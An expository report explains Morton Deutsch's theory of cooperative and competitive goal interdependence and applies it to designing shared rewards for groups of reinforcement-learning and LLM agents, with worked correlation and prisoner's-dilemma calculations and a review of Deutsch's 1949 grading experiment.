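# Deutsch's goal interdependence and the design of rewards for groups of AI agents

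## Deutsch's theory and what it assumes

Social interdependence theory, from social psychology, describes when people help, obstruct or ignore one another. Morton Deutsch (1920–2017), an American psychologist, developed it in the late 1940s. He explained all three behaviors by whether one person's success in reaching a goal makes another's success more likely, makes it less likely, or doesn't affect it. The theory has so far been applied mostly in schools and workplaces. It may also apply to artificial intelligence, since engineers now often run several AI agents in one environment and write the formula that defines each agent's success. They can write these formulas so that the agents succeed together, or so that one agent's success makes the others less likely to succeed. It is less clear whether the agents will then behave as Deutsch expected people to behave, because the theory assumes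 a good deal about people.

### Three kinds of link

Deutsch flew thirty bombing missions as a navigator in the Second World War. In 1945 he joined the Research Center for Group Dynamics, which the psychologist Kurt Lewin had just founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Deutsch (1999) recalls in *A Personal Perspective on the Development of Social Psychology* that his doctoral work began with thoughts about the atomic bombs dropped on Japan and how the nations on the new United Nations Security Council might deal with one another. Lewin's center pushed its students towards theory, and Deutsch turned his worry about war into a general question about what cooperation and competition are and what each leads to, whether among individuals, groups or nations. His thesis was *The effects of cooperation and competition upon group process* (1948). In 1949 he published two journal articles,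 one presenting the theory and the other reporting an experiment in which he graded students either together or against one another.

Lewin had already treated the interdependence of members' goals as central to how groups work. According to Coleman (2018), in *Ten Major Scientific Contributions*, Deutsch then separated the different ways in which goals can depend on each other. He did this through a thought experiment in which two wild, unsocialised creatures meet in a forest, with no history and no expectations. He asked what would move them towards each other, against each other, or away, and concluded that it would be how they saw their fates as linked.

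Deutsch defines goal interdependence using probabilities. For two parties, A and B, each with a goal, P(B) is the probability that B reaches its goal, and P(B | A) is that probability given that A reaches its own. The link between their goals is positive if P(B | A) is larger than P(B), negative if it is smaller, and absent if the two are equal.

Two people carrying a sofa up a staircase have positive interdependence, which Deutsch called "promotive" in 1949, because neither can get the sofa to the top alone. Two finalists for a single job have negative interdependence, which he called "contrient". If one gets the job, the other's chance falls to zero. Two strangers doing the same crossword in different cities have no interdependence, since either can finish or give up without affecting the other.

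### From the link to behaviour

A link between goals concerns only people's chances of reaching them, so the theory also has to explain how the link affects what people do. Fitria (2024), in *Teori Kooperasi dan Kompetisi Morton Deutsch*, an Indonesian summary of Deutsch's later account, describes the theory as starting by combining two distinctions, one between types of link between goals and the other between types of action. An action is effective if it raises the actor's own chances of reaching the goal and "bungling" if it lowers them.

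Suppose B does something that raises or lowers B's chances of reaching its goal. A's chances then move in the same direction if the link between their goals is positive, and in the opposite direction if it is negative. A responds to the change in A's own chances, so the sign of A's response is the sign of the link (+1 or −1) times the sign of B's action (+1 or −1).

The response has three parts, and they carry most of the theory's psychology.

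Substitutability is the willingness to let another's action take the place of one's own. The idea came from Lewin's circle, where researchers had studied whether one activity could substitute for another that the experimenter had interrupted. All division of labour depends on substitutability, since a person who never accepted anyone else's work in place of their own would have to do everything alone.

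Cathexis is liking people or actions that help us and disliking those that hinder us. Deutsch took the word from psychoanalysis and explained it in evolutionary terms, saying that creatures tend to approach what benefits them and to avoid or attack what harms them. Fitria objects that the term belongs to Freud's account of instinctual drives, and that Deutsch applied it to reactions that start from a person's understanding of the situation without explaining how the drives work there. The objection seems fair, though Deutsch's prediction about liking and disliking is clear enough to test.

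Inducibility is the readiness to be influenced by others, which includes taking their advice, doing what they ask, and helping with what they are doing. Its negative form is resistance, which can extend to doing the opposite of what others want.

Crossing the two types of link with the two types of action gives four cells.

| Link and action | Substitutability | Cathexis | Inducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
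| Positive link, effective action | Accept the act in place of one's own | Like the act and the person | Go along with it and help |
| Positive link, bungling action | Reject it; someone must do the work again | Dislike | Resist, correct or take over |
| Negative link, effective action | Reject it; one's own effort must now increase | Dislike | Resist and obstruct |
| Negative link, bungling action | Accept it; it spares one an effort | Welcome | Let it happen, or encourage it |

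In a relay race, the same mistake can provoke opposite reactions. When a runner drops the baton, the teammate waiting at the next change resents it, because the drop accomplishes nothing the team needed and the teammate must now run faster to make up the loss. A runner on the rival team is pleased, because the drop helps their team just as a faster leg would have. The two observers need not differ in character to react differently. A spectator with no stake in the race has no link to the runner, so the multiplication gives zero and the theory predicts indifference.

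Deutsch needs a further premise to conclude that cooperation is friendlier than competition, because each type of link in the table has one row with a positive response and one with a negative response. His chapter in *The Essentials of Teamworking* (2005), edited by West, Tjosvold and Smith, states that people's actions in a group must be "more frequently effective than bungling". If a fraction q of the other party's actions is effective, the average sign of the response is 2q − 1 under a positive link and 1 − 2q under a negative one. At q = 0.8 these are +0.6 and −0.6. At q = 0.5 both are zero, and below that the signs reverse, so teammates would respond negatively to one another and rivals would respond positively. The premise is reasonable for adults doing ordinary tasks, but much less safe for a learning program early in training, when its actions are close to random.

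Given that premise, the three processes imply different behaviour in cooperative and competitive groups. Members whose goals depend positively on one another listen to each other's ideas, divide the work and want their colleagues to become more capable, because a stronger colleague is an asset. Competitors mislead each other or stop talking, duplicate one another's efforts, and treat any gain in the other's power as a threat. If they do split a job, they keep checking on the other half. Deutsch predicts that cooperative groups will be highly productive, provided the task calls for communication, coordination, division of labour or shared resources. Tjosvold and Johnson (2000), in *Deutsch's theory of cooperation and competition*, report that meta-analyses of hundreds of studies support the broad pattern in people, with cooperative goals promoting exchange and, through it, group productivity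 and individual learning.

Cooperation can also go wrong through the same three processes. A group that divides its labour can split into specialists who compete for scarce resources. Liking for fellow members can harden into favouritism towards one's own group. Readiness to be influenced can become conformity, so that members stop contributing their own views. Fitria also includes here the member who takes the benefits of belonging and contributes nothing, but substitutability arguably explains this free-riding better. Under a positive link, I share in the result whoever does the work, so if a colleague's work can replace mine, I have a reason to leave the work to the colleague.

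### Mixed, one-sided and perceived links

Deutsch regarded pure cooperation and pure competition as idealisations. Most real situations contain some of each, and the economist Thomas Schelling called such situations "mixed-motive". *Cooperation, Competition, and Conflict* (Deutsch, 2014) gives the example of Deutsch's five-year-old son and a friend, who both wanted to be the first to water a garden with the hose. Their goals conflicted because only one could be first, but both also wanted to water the flowers, which they could have done by taking turns. Instead, they tugged at the hose until neither could use it, and then started to punch each other.

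Coleman and Deutsch (2015), in *Morton Deutsch*, describe a more abstract version with two parties and two options. Each party's narrow self-interest favours option B, but both lose if both choose B, and both gain if both choose A. They gain even more if they agree to take turns making the choice that most benefits the other. Situations of this general kind are social dilemmas, in which each party gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. Whether the link between the parties is positive or negative depends on which outcomes one compares.

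Deutsch also distinguished conflict from competition. He used "conflict" to mean that one party's activity obstructs or interferes with another's, which can happen even when both want the same thing. For example, a couple may quarrel over how to treat their son's mosquito bites. So when two people get in each other's way, that is weak evidence that their goals are opposed, because they may disagree about means or simply be clumsy. The same is true of two programs that repeatedly interfere with each other.

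Dependence can also be one-sided. If A's actions matter a great deal to B but nothing B does matters to A, A holds most of the power. Suppose a bus driver and a passenger both want to reach the terminus by nine. They will arrive together or be late together, so their successes are almost perfectly correlated, yet only the driver's actions affect when they arrive. Any measure based only on how often two parties succeed together, such as the correlation between two agents' rewards, misses this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

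The most important qualification for design is that, in Deutsch's theory, people act on the interdependence they perceive, which Lewin's contemporary Kurt Koffka had distinguished from objective interdependence. Two employees who believe that the firm will pay only one bonus will treat each other as rivals, even if the firm would pay two. People can easily make this kind of mistake. As Molho and Balliet (2017) point out in *Navigating Interdependent Social Situations*, people in everyday life rarely have direct knowledge of how their own and others' decisions affect the outcomes they want, so they have to infer it from whatever cues they have, including how the other person behaves.

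After years of experiments on conflict, Deutsch proposed his "crude law of social relations": the typical effects of a kind of relationship also tend to bring that relationship about. Cooperation makes people open and trusting, which makes further cooperation more likely. Competition likewise produces suspicion and coercion, which lead to more competition. Coleman describes this as a reinforcing feedback loop, and adds that Deutsch chose the word "crude" because the effects did not always appear. If the law holds even roughly, two groups with the same incentives can settle into different behaviour because they started differently, so incentives would be one of several causes of behaviour.

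### Linked outcomes and linked means

David and Roger Johnson, education researchers who built much of their work on Deutsch's theory, divided interdependence into two kinds. In outcome interdependence, which covers goals and rewards, what each person gets depends on what others achieve. Means interdependence concerns how the work gets done, through tasks, resources and roles. A teacher who gives four pupils a single mark for a joint report links their outcomes. Giving each pupil a quarter of the source material links their resources. Making one pupil the writer and another the checker links their roles, and also links their tasks if the checker cannot start until the writer has finished.

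Interdependence of means and interdependence of outcomes can each exist without the other. Two rival chemists who must share one instrument depend on each other for means, but their outcomes remain opposed. Four pupils who complete separate worksheets for one shared mark have linked outcomes but almost nothing to cooperate on. Deutsch's condition on productivity, that the task must call for coordination or sharing, amounts to requiring linked means.

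In his later work on justice, Deutsch distinguished four rules for dividing what a group earns, each of which affects the outcome links between members. Under winner-take-all, the best performer gets everything, which sets every member against the rest. Under equal shares, everyone gains when the total rises. Under payment in proportion to contribution, the link is negative if the total is fixed, because one member's larger contribution shrinks everyone else's share. If the total grows with the work, each member can be paid for their own part and the link may disappear. Under payment by need, the link depends on whether the total can cover everyone's needs. A designer of AI agents chooses among rules like these when writing a reward formula. The formula does not change the links between means, which depend on the environment: who can see what, who can send messages to whom, and whether any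 agent could do the job alone.

### Agents, rewards and policies

In machine learning, an agent is a program that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions in it. It chooses them using a policy, usually a neural network that takes in the observation and gives a probability to each possible action. The reward is a number that the environment returns after an action, such as +1 for a point won in a game. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error. After the agent has acted and received rewards, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward than expected more probable. This may repeat millions of times.

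Each agent aims to maximize its reward over time. If the rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the usual target is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a discount factor a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. When several agents share an environment, one agent's actions can change another's rewards. The designer can also make one agent's reward depend directly on another's success.

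A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. An LLM agent is an LLM that acts through tools and messages over many steps, for example by running code, searching files or writing to other agents. Developers also use reinforcement learning on these models, but normally before the model is given its task or its present teammates. Whoever deploys the agent then states its goal in a written instruction, and the network usually stays fixed while the agent works. If the instruction mentions a reward for the team's total earnings, the agent has read a description of that reward but may never have been trained on it.

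### Five assumptions

Deutsch could assume that his subjects had goals, roughly understood how those goals were connected, and had feelings about the connection. A designer who expects the same behavior from a group of AI agents has to make five assumptions.

1. The reward is the agent's goal. Reinforcement learning favours policies that earned reward during training, which is weaker than producing an agent that aims at reward. An LLM agent also brings habits from its earlier training, such as politeness or a bias towards agreement, and these may outweigh whatever the instruction tells it to maximise.

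2. The agent perceives the link. A game-playing agent may have no explicit representation of another agent's reward, and the link can reach it only through the rewards it happens to collect in training. If the situations in which the other's success matters are rare, the policy may hardly reflect them. An LLM agent can learn of the link from a sentence, provided that the sentence is there and the agent takes it into account.

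3. The agent can tell which actions help. All four cells of Deutsch's table depend on sorting effective acts from bungling ones. When ten agents receive one shared number, that number does not show which of them earned it. Working this out is the problem of credit assignment, and it gets harder as the group grows.

4. The three psychological processes, or something that does their work, turn the link into conduct. A game-playing agent need not like anyone. Still, if a teammate's goal pays it as much as its own, training gives it no reason to insist on scoring itself, which resembles substitutability. Many training methods also keep a running estimate of future reward, and this estimate can rise after a teammate's good move, much as Deutsch expected liking to do. Inducibility has a counterpart wherever attending to another agent's signals has paid off. These are likenesses of function, and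 a training method can supply one of them without the others.

5. The agent's goals stay the same from one situation to the next. A policy that cooperated under one set of rewards may do something quite different against an unfamiliar partner, or in a game with a slightly changed layout. With an LLM agent, a new instruction can replace the goal between one task and the next, and a persuasive message from another agent may shift it partway through.

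## How to calculate and set the correlation between rewards

Deutsch defined the link between goals in terms of probabilities of success. Rewards usually come in amounts, so a designer needs a measure that also works for points or money. The obvious candidate is the correlation, a number from −1 to +1 that describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together.

For goals that a party either reaches or misses, the correlation agrees with Deutsch's definition. Score success as 1 and failure as 0. The covariance of the two scores, which is the top half of the correlation formula, is then

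P(A) × (P(B | A) − P(B))

and this is positive, negative or zero exactly when Deutsch's link is. Two finalists for one job have a correlation of −1. If A and B each succeed half the time, and B succeeds 70% of the time when A does, the correlation is +0.4.

Economists have also used this correlation. In *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games*, Zizzo (2004) calls the correlation between two players' payoffs the "harmony" of a game, and averages it over all pairs when there are more than two players. The derivations and worked figures below are original to this report unless a source is named.

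### What sharing changes

The simplest way to link agents' rewards is to replace part of each agent's reward with the group's average:

new reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × group average

The sharing weight τ runs from 0, where each agent keeps what it earns, to 1, where all agents receive the same team reward. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed motives among LLM agents the same way, as a weighted sum of a private payoff and a shared team payoff.

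Suppose two agents have original rewards r₁ and r₂. After sharing, their rewards still add up to r₁ + r₂, but the difference between them shrinks from r₁ − r₂ to (1 − τ)(r₁ − r₂).

Now let S be the variance of the sum of the original rewards (how much the total moves around from one outcome to the next) and D the variance of their difference. The covariance of any two quantities is (S − D)/4. If the agents are symmetric, so that their rewards vary equally, each reward has variance (S + D)/4, and dividing one by the other gives a correlation of (S − D)/(S + D). Sharing multiplies the difference by (1 − τ) and so multiplies its variance by (1 − τ)². The new correlation is

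(S − (1 − τ)²D) / (S + (1 − τ)²D)

When two agents have unrelated rewards, S = D, and τ = 0.5 gives a correlation of +0.6. To reach a target correlation ρ, a designer can solve for τ using (1 − τ)² = (S/D) × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). For the same two agents, a correlation of +0.9 requires a τ of about 0.77.

The symmetry condition matters in practice. Suppose the two rewards are unrelated but B's vary a hundred times as widely as A's, perhaps because B trades in dollars and A in cents. With τ at only 0.1, A's new reward is 0.95 of its own plus 0.05 of B's, but B's part varies about five times as widely as A's. The correlation between the two agents' new rewards is then +0.98. Rescaling the rewards to a similar spread before sharing them avoids this distortion.

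### A prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

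If all four outcomes are equally likely, the sums are 6, 5, 5 and 2, with variance S = 2.25. The differences are 0, 5, −5 and 0, with variance D = 12.5. The correlation is therefore −10.25/14.75, or −0.69. Sharing changes the payoffs as follows.

| τ | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect on a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect on a defector | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | −0.69 |
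| 0.4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 | +0.06 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | +0.64 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | +1 |

Against a defector, cooperating is the better move when τ is above 0.4. Against a cooperator, defecting yields 5 − 2.5τ and cooperating yields 3, so cooperating is better only when τ is above 0.8. Cooperation is therefore each player's best choice whatever the other does only when τ is above 0.8, where the correlation is above +0.64.

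When τ is between 0.4 and 0.8, the agents play a different game, in which each wants to do the opposite of the other and the stable outcomes are those in which one exploits the other. The correlation between their rewards turns positive in the middle of this range, at a τ of about 0.58. A designer who stopped there because the agents' interests agreed on balance would leave them competing over who gets to defect.

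Zizzo studied a rule similar to the sharing rule, which adds β times the other player's payoff to each player's own. When a lone cooperator gets nothing, mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium (an outcome where neither player gains by changing only its own move) once β reaches (d − a)/a, where d is the lone defector's payoff and a is the payoff for mutual cooperation. This threshold is 2/3 for the payoffs used here. Under the sharing rule, the other player's reward counts τ/(2 − τ) as much as one's own, which equals 2/3 at τ = 0.8, so the two calculations agree.

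Zizzo also proved that a large enough β always makes the outcome with the highest total an equilibrium, though not necessarily the only one. If the payoff for mutual defection rises from 1 to 3 and the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Under a full team reward, two cooperators now get 4 each, two defectors get 3 each, and a mixed pair gets 2.5 each. Mutual defection is therefore also an equilibrium, even with a reward correlation of +1, because a defector who switches alone makes both agents worse off. The two would have to switch together, and sharing rewards doesn't solve that coordination problem.

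### Pure rivals and large groups

If one agent's gain always equals the other's loss, S is zero and the formula gives −1 for every τ below 1. Sharing turns the rewards r₁ and −r₁ into (1 − τ)r₁ and −(1 − τ)r₁, which are smaller but just as opposed. At τ = 1 both rewards are always zero, so their correlation is undefined and the agents have nothing to learn from. To get agents to cooperate in such a game, a designer has to add something that both can gain or lose, as experimenters did with the video game Pong when they changed what a player earns for scoring.

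The correlation behaves very differently in games that are nearly zero-sum. If S is 1% of D, the correlation starts at −0.98 and crosses zero at τ = 0.9.

The larger the group, the less negative the correlation between every pair of agents' rewards can be. For n agents whose rewards have equal variance and the same correlation ρ in every pair, the variance of the total reward is proportional to 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Variance can't be negative, so ρ can't be lower than −1/(n − 1). This minimum is −1 for two agents, −0.5 for three and about −0.01 for a hundred. Group size doesn't affect the maximum, because a team reward gives every pair a correlation of +1 in a group of any size.

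A winner-take-all contest has the lowest correlation between rewards that is possible for its number of contestants. In Deutsch's terms, A's victory still cuts B's chance to zero, but with a hundred equal contestants B's chance was only 1% to begin with. The incentive to obstruct a particular rival is also weaker in a large contest. If one of two equal finalists disables the other, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 100%, while one of a hundred contestants who disables a single rival goes only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 99. The incentive remains strong if an agent can sabotage all its rivals at once.

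It also disappears if the contestants form two camps. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, note that two agents on the same team have a correlation of +1 and two agents on opposite sides of a two-team zero-sum game have −1. For five-a-side robot soccer, the average over all 45 pairs is −1/9, the lowest possible average for ten agents. This average of about −0.11 could be mistaken for mild rivalry, even though the two teams' rewards are directly opposed.

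Partial sharing also weakens as the group grows. If n agents start with unrelated rewards of equal spread, sharing gives every pair a correlation of

(1 − (1 − τ)²) / (1 + (n − 1)(1 − τ)²)

At τ = 0.5, the correlation is +0.6 for two agents, +0.23 for ten and +0.03 for a hundred. The same τ therefore gives quite different correlations in groups of different sizes.

### The correlation moves with behaviour

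The figure of −0.69 for the prisoner's dilemma is based on all four outcomes being equally likely, but real players don't choose at random, and trained agents do so even less. The same payoffs can produce different correlations depending on how the players behave. If two players always match each other's moves, sometimes both cooperating and sometimes both defecting, their rewards are always equal and the correlation is +1. If they always choose opposite moves, it is −1. If both always defect, their rewards never vary and the correlation is undefined.

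Suppose instead that each player cooperates independently with some fixed probability. The correlation between their rewards is −0.88 if both cooperate 90% of the time and −0.51 if both cooperate 10% of the time. The more cooperative pair looks more opposed because almost all of its rounds end in mutual cooperation, so most of the variation in rewards comes from the few rounds in which one player exploits the other.

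Assuming that all outcomes are equally likely doesn't fully solve the problem, because the correlation then depends on how the options are listed. Zizzo points out that duplicating a strategy changes it. For example, giving each player a second "defect" button, identical to the first, moves the correlation in the dilemma from −0.69 to −0.62.

Most learning environments have no table of outcomes to average over, so a designer has to run the agents many times and correlate the rewards they collect. The resulting correlation depends on the agents' current policies as well as the reward formula, and it may change during training even if the formula stays fixed.

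### Correlation is not incentive

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's policy according to how the agent's own actions affect its own reward. For two agents under the sharing rule, the effect of an action by agent 1 is

(1 − τ/2) × its effect on r₁ + (τ/2) × its effect on r₂

This expression depends on whether the action raises or lowers each reward, and by how much, but not on the correlation between the rewards. At τ = 0.5, a point for the other agent counts a third as much as a point for the agent itself, and at τ = 1 they count equally.

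The expression extends to larger groups. An agent's own reward then has weight 1 − τ + τ/n and each other agent's reward has weight τ/n. An action that costs the actor c and brings the others a total benefit of b pays off once

τ > nc / (b + (n − 1)c)

With two agents, c = 2 and b = 3, this gives the 0.8 of the prisoner's dilemma. If an action lowers the agent's individual reward by 1 and raises the others' by 2 in total, the required τ is 0.67 for two agents, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. An agent in a large group may therefore need something very close to a full team reward before it gains from helping the others, even when the help raises the group's total. If b is smaller than c, no τ is enough, which is the right result because the action would lower the total.

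Two agents' rewards can also correlate strongly when neither agent can help or hinder the other. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe two agents that each find their way out of a separate, identical maze. Giving both agents the average of their two rewards makes the correlation perfect, but each should still do what it would have done alone. In the Johnsons' terms, the agents have outcome interdependence without means interdependence.

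Shared luck also raises the correlation without changing the players' incentives. If a coin toss adds 10 to both players' payoffs on heads in the original prisoner's dilemma, the correlation rises from −0.69 to +0.78, but defecting still gives a higher payoff in every case, by exactly as much as before. A simulated environment will inflate measured correlations in the same way if some levels are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone.

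Part of an agent's reward may lie outside its control. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) separates a game into a strategic component, which determines what each player gains by switching moves, and a nonstrategic component, which doesn't affect that choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player averages 4 when the other cooperates and 0.5 when the other defects, and its own move can't change which of these applies. Subtracting those averages leaves payoffs of plus or minus 1 against a cooperator and plus or minus 0.5 against a defector. This preserves every incentive but changes the correlation from −0.69 to +0.10. The negative correlation therefore came mostly from a part of the payoffs that a self-interested learner has no reason to respond to.

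The correlation does not depend on the size or average of the rewards. Zizzo proved that it stays the same when one player's payoffs are multiplied by any positive number or a constant is added to them. The correlation can therefore be +1 whether two agents both lose large amounts or both earn small ones.

Even so, a game's harmony is a fairly good predictor of how often people cooperate. Zizzo reports that in earlier experiments with Tan, the correlation between harmony and the average rate of cooperation ranged from 0.56 to 0.96. It was higher for familiar games such as the prisoner's dilemma and lower for randomly generated games. *Game harmony* (Zizzo and Tan, 2011) tested the idea further on both kinds of game. *Perceived harmony, similarity and cooperation in 2 x 2 games*, also by Zizzo and Tan, found that simple regressions could explain around half of the variance in average cooperation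 rates under certain conditions.

Zizzo suggests two reasons. People may treat a harmonious game as similar to one in which interests agree completely, or harmony may make them more likely to ask what the pair should do instead of what each player should do alone. Either reason would fit Deutsch's view that people act on the link they perceive between their goals. An agent trained only on its own reward starts without such a habit, but an LLM agent might have picked one up from human writing.

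### Other measures of common and opposed interest

The social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut published an index of "correspondence of outcomes" in 1978. They divided the variation in each person's outcome into the effect of the person's own action, the effect of the partner's action, and the effect of the particular combination of their actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers one's own reward by 1.5 on average and raises the other's by 3.5. The correlation is negative because each move changes the two rewards in opposite directions. Their index combines the three effects and simplifies to (S − D)/(S + D), so it equals the correlation whenever the two rewards have the same variance.

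The separate pieces are more useful for design than the index. About 83% of the variation in a player's reward comes from the other player's move alone, and about 15% from its own. Calculating this breakdown for each agent shows one-sided dependence, such as a passenger's dependence on the bus driver, which the correlation does not show.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that any two-player game is the sum of a common-interest game, in which both players receive (r₁ + r₂)/2, and a zero-sum game, in which one receives (r₁ − r₂)/2 and the other receives (r₂ − r₁)/2. According to *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016), the two parts are orthogonal, meaning that neither contains any part of the other, so the split is unique. The sharing rule leaves the common-interest game unchanged and multiplies the payoffs in the zero-sum game by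 1 − τ.

In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. Acting independently, both go to the beach, where the first earns $300 and the second $100. If the second vendor went to the airport instead, the first would earn $600 and the second $80. Their total would rise from $400 to $680, but the second vendor would earn $20 less.

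A little sharing fixes this, because the second vendor does better at the airport once τ passes 0.125. With all four outcomes equally likely, the correlation at that point is only +0.18, compared with +0.64 at the threshold in the prisoner's dilemma. The correlation at which cooperation becomes the better choice therefore depends on the game.

More sharing isn't always safer either. Between τ = 0.125 and τ = 0.75, the only stable outcome is the best one, in which the vendors earn $680 between them. Above 0.75, a second stable outcome appears, in which the vendors have swapped places and earn $440 between them. It is stable because the first vendor now cares so much about the total that it won't compete with the second vendor for the beach. Kalai and Kalai propose a side payment instead of a sharing rule. The vendors earn the $680 and divide it $440 to $240, but they must be able to make binding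 agreements.

For testing AI systems, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo measure the dependence between agents in three steps. They first measure "action dependency", which is how much an agent's behaviour changes when different agents fill the other places in the environment, and "reward dependency", which is how much its average reward changes. They then correlate two agents' average rewards across the different line-ups to find out whether the dependence is cooperative or competitive. Measuring dependency first makes sense because a correlation of zero doesn't imply independence. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the correlation is zero when τ is about 0.58, but one player's cooperation still raises the other's reward by about 2 points on average.

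Other measures are based on behavior. In *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, someone asks for a number that places a game between the extremes of constant-sum and common-payoff. One reply proposes the correlation. Another scores B by where B's choice falls between the worst and the best that B could have done for A. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gets the highest score and a defector the lowest, regardless of their incentives. A's score towards B can also differ from B's towards A. This score measures an agent's behavior well, but a designer can't set it by writing a formula.

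*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) studies people who act through AI agents and bounds how far their welfare falls short of the ideal. The gap depends only partly on how well the people's interests agree with one another. It also depends on how well each agent's goals match those of the person it acts for, and on how capable the agents are.

Hao and colleagues' "deviation gain" is the closest thing to a direct measure of incentive. It is the most that an agent could add to its own expected reward by changing its policy while all the others keep theirs. For two cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma it is 2 − 2.5τ, which falls from 2 at τ = 0 to zero at τ = 0.8. Anyone can calculate it by hand for a game with a payoff table. But if agents have to learn the game, finding the least sharing that makes cooperation worthwhile requires training them at many values of τ, and the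 answer then also depends on how well they learn.

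## Students graded together or against one another

Deutsch tested his theory on fifty engineering students who were taking introductory psychology at MIT. Instead of attending their regular classes, they met in ten groups of five, three hours a week for six weeks. In the first week all the groups discussed the same problem, and Deutsch paired those whose discussions he rated as about equally productive. He then tossed a coin to decide which group in each pair would have a cooperative grading rule and which a competitive one.

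In each of the next five weeks, every group solved a logic puzzle and then spent fifty minutes on a "human relations problem", which it answered with a letter of advice. In one of these problems, a college president asks why honest students have begun to cheat and what the college can do about it. Under both rules, the five students had to hand in one solution to the puzzle and one letter.

### The grading rules as rewards

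In a cooperative group, all five students received the same rank, from 1 to 5, based on how their group compared with four others. In a competitive group, each student received a different rank, based on how much they had contributed to the group's answer. The ranks for the human relations problems counted towards the course grade. On the puzzles, the best average earned an exemption from a term paper for every member of the top cooperative group and for the top student in each competitive group.

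Any two students' ranks had a correlation of +1 within a cooperative group and −0.25, the lowest possible for five people, within a competitive group. But the cooperative groups also competed with one another, so the cooperative rule linked students positively within a group and negatively between groups.

| Two students | Cooperative rule | Competitive rule |
|---|---|---|
| In the same group | +1 | −0.25 |
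| In different groups under the same rule | −0.25 | 0 |
| Average over all 24 others under the same rule | −0.04 | −0.04 |

The averages are equal because both rules produce the same set of ranks. Among twenty-five students, five get a 1, five get a 2, and so on, so everyone has one chance in five of the top rank under either rule. Deutsch complained that most earlier experiments had not tried to equalise the chance of a reward in this way. But using the same set of ranks also means that his cooperative rule moved competition from inside the groups to between them, without reducing the total amount of competition.

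Deutsch acknowledged that competition between groups had partly produced the cooperation within them, and the cooperative students reported a stronger wish to outdo other groups. He replied that the members of each group still had positively linked goals, by definition. That is true, but it doesn't show whether those linked goals or the competition between groups caused their behaviour. Deutsch cites a 1929 study by Maller in which schoolchildren did more for their group when boys competed against girls than under any other cooperative arrangement. Deutsch's own groups also had the motivation of a contest, but they had little opportunity to hinder one another because they met at different times.

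A second difficulty is that the competitive rule gave students no reward for producing a good letter. A group of five that wrote an excellent letter received the same ranks, from 1 to 5, as a group that wrote a terrible one. A poor letter could result from indifference to its quality as easily as from hostility between the members. Deutsch compared only two conditions. A third, in which each student earned marks for their own contribution against a fixed standard, would have helped to separate these explanations.

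The links between students' grades were also weaker than they appear in the table, because the rest of the course grade came from papers. If the two parts had equal weight and equal variance, and students' marks on the papers were unrelated, the correlation between course grades within a group would have been +0.5 for students graded together and −0.125 for students graded against one another.

### What the students did

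Up to four observers sat about five feet from the students' table. One of them, who had trained for about thirty hours, classified each remark by speaker, recipient, length and purpose, such as encouraging someone or blocking an idea. All the observers rated each session as a whole, and the students filled in questionnaires. Three judges graded the letters, with instructions not to guess which groups were cooperative.

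All 39 students who took the final questionnaire could describe the grading method, and most of those graded under each method preferred it to the other.

Cooperative groups coordinated their efforts more than competitive groups, paid more attention to one another, and had less trouble making themselves understood. They also agreed with each other's ideas more often, and were more likely to split the letter into parts and work on these at the same time. In competitive groups, one student usually wrote the letter. Sometimes the others supervised, apparently because they thought the writing would earn credit and so couldn't leave it to a rival. In other groups, the writer was a conscientious student, and the rest carried on with the discussion and never looked at the result, apparently because they thought only the talking would earn credit.

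The observers rated the cooperative groups as friendlier on both tasks. On the human relations problems, a larger share of the cooperative students' remarks were encouraging and a smaller share were aggressive. On the puzzles, the two kinds of groups did not clearly differ in these remarks. Deutsch suggests that people have a harder time finding excuses for blocking someone when everyone can check whether the answer is right.

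Cooperative groups also solved the puzzles faster and wrote longer letters. On a nine-point scale of helpfulness, the judges rated their letters 2.04 points higher on average. The cooperative group scored higher in all five pairs, by between 0.54 and 3.52 points. The judges often disagreed, and they ranked one cooperative group's letter second, third and eighth out of ten.

On the human relations problems, the observers saw no significant difference in the average individual's productivity. The groups did differ in group productivity, which counted only the ideas that a group had agreed on and accepted as a basis for action. Competitive students apparently had ideas that were about as good, but their groups made less use of them. This is probably the most useful result in the thesis for anyone designing a group of agents, because it suggests that a competitive reward can waste the members'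 ability.

### Predictions that did not hold up

Deutsch had no direct measure of substitutability. He predicted that contributions would be less equal in cooperative groups, since one member's contribution could spare the others the effort, and the data supported this prediction, though not conclusively. Free-riding would produce the same inequality, but cooperative students felt more obligation to take part, and the observers rated them as no less interested in the tasks than competitive students. Both findings count against free-riding here.

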